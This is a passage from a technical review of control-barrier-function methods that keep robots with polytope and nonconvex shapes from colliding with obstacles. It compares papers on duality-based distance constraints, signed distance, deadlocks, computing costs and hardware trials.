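- a 5.5 m route among four scattered obstacles

At the straight corridor, the robot slowed down, turned 90 degrees to line up with it, and sped up again once inside. A circle around the robot's rectangular outline would be 0.68 m across, too wide to fit.

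The robot had to find the obstacles itself, using two depth cameras, while a third camera tracked its position. The software updated a 2.5 cm resolution map ten times a second and grouped the occupied parts into polytopes three times a second. With four obstacles, computing each walking plan took about 25 ms, which would allow at most about 40 plans a second. On the onboard computer, the CBF condition added an average of 1.55 ms compared with polytope constraints that only forbade contact. Liao and colleagues do not report how often the two control loops actually ran.

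They report no collisions in the real trials, but they don't say how many trials there were or whether the robot ever got stuck. Without the number of trials, the lack of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because a robot with a 10% chance of a collision in each run still has a 35% chance of completing ten runs without one. The real trials show that the whole system can work with imperfect sensing and movement, but the only failure rates come from Gazebo simulations.

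*Stop to Decide* (Suo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites the A1 work as the closest comparison for its experiments in tight spaces, and these researchers did count their trials. They did not use CBFs. Their robot, a Unitree Go2 measuring 75 by 35 cm, had to turn a corner in a 55 cm corridor. When it turned on the spot, it completed 14 of 20 trials and touched the wall 12 times. When it turned halfway, moved forward and then finished the turn, it completed all 20 without contact.

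Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues drove a wheeled robot around a laboratory using their own controller, and ran the ICRA method only in the simulated benchmark. Later hardware trials therefore do not necessarily add evidence for the duality method.

The maze simulations leave out several sources of error that affect a real robot. Each cell of the A1's map is 2.5 cm wide, nearly as much as the robot's 3 cm clearance. Errors in locating the robot and differences between its planned and actual steps also use up some of that clearance. Liao and colleagues leave the differences in steps to future work.

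Delay is another source of error. At its target speed of 0.5 m/s, the A1 moves a little over 1 cm during a 25 ms solve, and about 17 cm between updates of the obstacle polytopes. Suo and colleagues measured the effect of such delays in a different task, where their robot had to recognise that it had reached the top of a small stepped platform. It overshot in 22 of 45 trials when it decided while moving, but in 1 of 45 when it paused first. Overshoots became more common as the robot travelled farther between control updates. Slow updates are less of a problem for the A1 while the obstacles around it stand still, but a moving obstacle could be well away from its last recorded position by the next update.

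## What later comparisons and nonconvex shapes reveal

Every shape in the proofs is a convex polytope, so both 2022 papers treat their L-shaped robots as two convex pieces that share one state and one input.

The word "nonconvex" can describe a shape or an optimization problem, and either can be nonconvex without the other. The sofa in the ACC paper is nonconvex, but its controller solves a convex QP. The ICRA controller has to solve a nonconvex problem even for a rectangle.

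### The cost of cutting shapes into pieces

In the ACC paper, the sofa's two arms and the corridor's three walls make six pairs, so the controller solves six distance QPs and one control QP each cycle. Every arm and wall has four faces, so each pair needs eight rates for its dual weights, or 48 in all. With two inputs and a slack variable for reaching the goal, the control QP has 51 variables.

Each pair also adds one safety condition, two cancellation equations and up to eight sign constraints, for a maximum of 66 constraints across the six pairs. Four input limits and two constraints related to the goal bring the total to the paper's maximum of 72. With circles instead of polytopes, six pairs would need only six safety conditions and no dual variables.

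The number of pairs is the number of robot pieces times the number of obstacle pieces, so computation grows quickly as shapes become more detailed. The method is poorly suited to curved shapes. A regular polygon drawn around a circle sticks out at its corners by 8% of the radius with 8 sides and by 2% with 16, and each extra side adds a variable to every pair that includes the shape. The method also requires the faces in advance, so a robot that discovers obstacles with its cameras, as the A1 did, must first turn its map into polytopes.

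Lutkus, Chong and Lindemann (2025), in *Nonconvex Obstacle Avoidance using Efficient Sampling-Based Distance Functions*, cover the robot and the obstacles with sample points instead of dividing them into pieces. They find the shortest distance between a robot point and an obstacle point, then subtract an allowance for the parts of the shapes between samples. Their motivating example is a C-shaped robot that can get past a rectangular obstacle if the controller uses the robot's true outline, but stops early if the controller treats the robot as a circle.

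Their formula for the allowance is wrong because it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances. Suppose two spikes point at each other across a gap of 1 m, and the nearest sample lies 0.1 m behind each tip. The sampled distance is 1.2 m, so its square is 0.44 m² too large, but the formula's allowance is only 0.02 m². Using unsquared distances would fix this, since subtracting 0.1 m for each shape always gives a safe estimate.

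The proof also assumes a robot that can move in any direction, and it shifts the sample points without rotating them, so it does not cover a sofa that has to turn a corner.

### Safe but stuck

Cutting a shape into pieces does not prevent the deadlocks that one-step controllers are prone to. Suppose a robot is inside a U-shaped obstacle made of three polytopes, and its goal lies behind the closed end. The robot drives up to the closed end and stops, because it would have to drive away from the goal first to get out.

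A recess makes such traps more likely, but a flat obstacle can also cause them. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a square robot that stalls beside a wide obstacle when the goal is behind the obstacle.

The ACC paper reports that the sofa can deadlock too. Sometimes its arms are too long for any controller to get it round the corner. In other cases the arms are so close to the walls that any turn would push one of them into a wall. The paper suggests adding a high-level planner that supplies a deadlock-free route at a low rate while the safety controller runs at its usual rate, but its simulations do not include one. The planner would also have to take account of the robot's shape, which the one in the A1 trials did not.

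Planning ahead also helps, but the ICRA controller can reverse out of a deadlock only if the benefit of reversing appears within its 11-step plan.

### Getting out of an overlap

A robot's map or position estimate can be slightly wrong, so its model may show an overlap even when the real robot has not hit anything. The minimum distance is then zero however the robot moves, and the ACC paper acknowledges that its controller will not return to safety. With the margin ε₁, the QP has no solution during an overlap. The margin requires the distance to grow, but the best bound the dual can give on its rate of change is zero.

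Chen and colleagues instead use signed distance, which they compute by shrinking the robot to a point and enlarging the obstacle to compensate. The enlarged obstacle is the set of all differences y − z between an obstacle point y and a robot point z. The shapes overlap exactly when this set contains the origin. If the origin is outside the set, its distance from the set is the gap between the shapes. If it is inside, its distance from the nearest face is the depth of the overlap.

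In the earlier one-dimensional example, the robot occupies x − 1 to x + 1 and the obstacle 4 to 6, so the enlarged obstacle runs from 3 − x to 7 − x. At x = 0, it starts 3 m from the origin, so the gap is 3 m. At x = 3.5, it runs from −0.5 to 3.5, so the signed distance is −0.5 m.

With signed distance as h and α(h) = h, the safety condition at x = 3.5 is −u ≥ 0.5, so the robot must back away at 0.5 m/s or more. If it always moved at the slowest permitted speed, the overlap would keep shrinking but never disappear. Chen and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the right-hand side of the condition. With their value of 0.2, the robot in the example would be clear within 1.25 s. In their own simulation, a rectangular robot that starts in an overlap is clear by 2.5 s, and the controller does not take the goal into account until then.

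Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already demonstrated recovery with an earlier version of the method in *Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation among Polytopic Sets*. They approximated the effect of rotation numerically and left the formal analysis of overlaps to later work. With four obstacles, a control cycle took 19.6 ms on average, nearly twice the simulated controller's intended update interval of 10 ms.

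The 2026 version replaces the approximation with an exact formula, but only in two dimensions. In that case, every edge of the enlarged obstacle is a copy of an edge of the robot or the obstacle, so its motion is easy to follow as the robot turns. In three dimensions, two nonparallel edges can create a new face that belongs to neither shape. The dual formulas in the ACC paper are not limited to two dimensions, though the paper tests them only there.

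### A direct comparison with the ACC method

Chen and colleagues also compared the ACC method with their own signed-distance controller, using code that Thirugnanam had shared and explained. A rectangular robot that could drive at up to 10 m/s and turn on the spot had to get round one obstacle. When the obstacle had four sides, the ACC method took a wider path and reached the goal later than the signed-distance controller. When it had six, the ACC method was more prone to infeasibility, while the signed-distance controller reached the goal. They tested one start and goal, and give no failure counts.

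The ACC method's wider path is more likely to come from squaring the distance than from what Chen and colleagues describe as a conservative lower bound on the derivative of the distance. The bound is unlikely to explain much of the wider path, because the QP can choose the best such bound, which equals the true derivative. With the same α, squaring halves the speed at which the robot may approach, so a fair comparison would need an α twice as large for the ACC method. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they made this adjustment.

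They link the infeasibility to the six-sided obstacle's extra rotations and changes of closest corner or edge, without identifying a mechanism. Sampling error could explain it. This robot can stand still, which always satisfies the ACC condition while the gap is at least ε₁, so in exact arithmetic the QP can become infeasible only after the gap falls below ε₁. Theorem 1 rules out such a fall for a controller that reacts continuously, but the simulated controller updated 200 times a second. At full speed the robot moves 5 cm between updates, and the closest corner can change in that time.

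Once the gap is below ε₁, the condition requires the robot to widen it, which may be impossible. Suppose the rectangle is parallel to a long flat face. Driving forwards or backwards leaves the gap unchanged, and turning either way brings a corner closer. If the gap is just above ε₁, the robot can satisfy the condition by standing still, but if it is just below, no input satisfies the condition.

Signed distance does not remove this problem. Chen and colleagues note that sampling effects can make their controller infeasible too. A larger margin or more frequent updates should help both methods.

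### A deadlock caused by turning parallel

The exact rotation formula also exposed a deadlock that the approximation in the 2025 version had hidden. For small turns, the gap between two flat faces is largest when the faces are parallel, so a controller that accounts for rotation tends to turn the robot until one of its faces is parallel to the obstacle. This helps a robot that can move sideways, but one on ordinary wheels can only drive along its heading and can get stuck.

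The sides of a robot's tapering nose face partly forwards. Turning one parallel to the obstacle points the robot into the obstacle, so it drives up to the surface and stalls. Chen and colleagues tested three robot shapes with the same goal, obstacle and settings. The robot whose face pointed partly forwards got stuck, while the other two, whose faces pointed sideways or partly backwards, reached the goal.

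To avoid this trap, Chen and colleagues used a rectangular robot in their other simulations with wheeled robots. A rectangle's long sides don't cause the trap, but its front face points straight ahead and so meets their condition for it. The ACC controller is probably susceptible too, since signed distance equals minimum distance while the shapes are apart.

### Faster planning with convex steps

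The ICRA controller optimizes the robot's motion and the separating planes together, which makes its problem nonconvex. Liu, Huang and Belta (2026), in *Iterative Convex Optimization with Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance among Polytopes*, alternate between the two. They start from the previous plan, compute the closest points at each planned position and place a plane through the obstacle's closest point. With the planes fixed and the robot's motion linearized, finding a better plan is a convex QP. They repeat these steps until the plan converges, for at most 50 rounds.

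With a 12-step plan, the average computing time in two dimensions was about 10 ms for a triangle, 11 ms for a rectangle and 23 ms for an L shape. Liu and colleagues say that this is faster than the ICRA method on the same maps and with the same robot shapes, but they give no timings of their own for that method. The published set-ups also differ:

| | Liu and colleagues | ICRA paper |
|---|---|---|
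| Processor | desktop Core i9, 3.2 GHz | laptop-class Xeon, 2.7 GHz |
| Solver | OSQP, for convex QPs | IPOPT, for nonlinear problems |
| Robot's motion | can turn on the spot | steers like a car |
| L shape | arms about 17 cm long, 8 cm thick | arms 11.4 cm long, 3 cm thick |
| Runs timed | 20 steps from each of 50 random starts | one run through each maze |

The rectangle is the closest comparison, because it measures 15 by 6 cm in both papers. Thirugnanam and colleagues report medians of 49 and 29 ms for it with an 11-step plan, about 2.5 to 4.5 times the average that Liu and colleagues report. The newer processor and simpler motion could explain part of that difference.

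Solving time also varies much less. For the rectangle, the standard deviation is about 2 ms, compared with 25 ms for the ICRA method in both mazes. This matters for real-time control because the ICRA method's slowest solves were its main problem. But Liu and colleagues do not report their own worst-case solving times.

The faster method has a weaker safety argument because, in each round, the constraint follows only one point of the robot for each obstacle. Suppose the rectangular robot, which turns about a point 2.5 cm from its rear edge, is parallel to a wall on its left and the constraint follows the rear left corner. Turning 0.1 radians to the left moves that corner about 2.5 mm away from the wall but brings the front left corner about 12 mm closer, and the constraint includes only the rear corner's movement. The next round can correct the error by finding the new closest point.

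However, the rounds may stop when the whole plan changes by less than 0.05, so a planned position can still shift by almost 5 cm. The rectangle has only 4.5 cm to spare on each side in these corridors. Liu and colleagues suggest a safety margin to allow for such errors but set it to zero in their tests, where they report no collisions. They leave a formal safety guarantee to future work.

They also steered an L-shaped robot through a three-dimensional maze of five walls, with an average computing time of about 14 ms for 12 steps. The 2022 papers include no three-dimensional tests.

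### Removing the kinks

The Berkeley group's follow-up avoids the kinks in the distance by changing the shapes. *Control Barrier Functions for Collision Avoidance Between Strongly Convex Regions*, first released in 2023 and revised in 2025, proves that the squared distance has a continuous derivative while the shapes are apart, provided that at least one of them is strongly convex. A strongly convex shape is, roughly, one whose surface curves outwards everywhere. A ball next to a flat wall has a single closest point, which slides smoothly as the ball moves, whereas a rectangle parallel to the wall has a whole edge of closest points.

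The controller can then compute the derivative directly, without searching over the rates of the dual weights. In the paper's quadrotor simulation, the control QP has 4 variables for 11 pairs of shapes, compared with 51 for the sofa's 6 pairs. The closest points also change smoothly enough for the controller to update them from one step to the next. Solving all 11 distance problems from scratch takes 7.17 ms, about a hundred times as long as updating the previous solutions. About 3% of the updates were too inaccurate and required solving at least one pair from scratch. The paper reports that the controller can run reliably at 500 Hz.

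Lutkus and colleagues call this approach computationally demanding, but the quadrotor timings suggest otherwise, at least for convex shapes.

The result does not apply to two polytopes, because neither is strongly convex. The kink comes from the flat faces, so removing it would require curving the sides, not just the corners. An arc with a radius of 1 m would make a 15 cm side bulge by only about 3 mm. The closest point would then slide from one corner to the other as the robot turned through about 0.15 radians, instead of jumping. The bulge would take up little room in the ICRA corridors, but the derivative would still change quickly when the sides were nearly parallel.

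Other methods keep the polygons but smooth the distance between them. A polygon's distance formula takes the largest or smallest of several values, which causes the kinks. Molnar's *Navigating Polytopes with Safety* replaces this maximum or minimum with a smooth approximation that has an explicit formula. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Free Smooth Control Barrier Function for Polygonal Collision Avoidance*, apply similar smoothing to the enlarged obstacle. Neither method has to solve a distance problem at every step.

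Chen and colleagues compared their method with Molnar's on a diamond-shaped robot that moved without turning. Molnar's method took about half the computing time, but the robot followed a wider path and slightly clipped the obstacle when the buffer was too small. Part of the difference in computing time is avoidable, because Chen and colleagues recomputed the enlarged obstacle at every step even though its shape never changed.

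### Moving obstacles and crowds

The ICRA paper assumes that obstacles stand still. The ACC paper simulates only fixed walls, but it explains how to include a moving obstacle by treating it as a robot that the controller cannot steer. The obstacle's motion then enters the bound on ḣ in the same way as the robot's own.

This requires knowing how the obstacle is moving, and the robot can no longer rely on standing still. In the one-dimensional example with a gap of 3 m, the condition lets the robot approach a fixed obstacle at up to 1.5 m/s. If the obstacle moves towards the robot at 2 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.5 m/s or faster. If it is cornered or cannot reverse that fast, no input satisfies the condition and Theorem 1 no longer applies.

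The method scales poorly with the number of robots because each pair needs its own dual weights. The ACC paper's general formula gives 100 variables for ten four-sided robots with two inputs each. But ten robots form 45 pairs, and eight dual rates per pair plus the 20 inputs make 380 variables. The formula seems to count dual weights per robot instead of per pair, so it understates the number of variables when there are many robots.

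Liu and colleagues reduce this burden by having robots plan in a fixed order, each treating the plans of those before it as moving obstacles. They demonstrate this with three robots passing one another in a maze. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots, but the robots must share their plans, which a pedestrian or unfamiliar vehicle would not do.

The ACC paper suggests using spheres for shapes that are far apart and polytopes only at close range. Switching to polytopes is safe, because the true gap is never smaller than the gap between the enclosing spheres. Switching back has to wait until the spheres no longer overlap.
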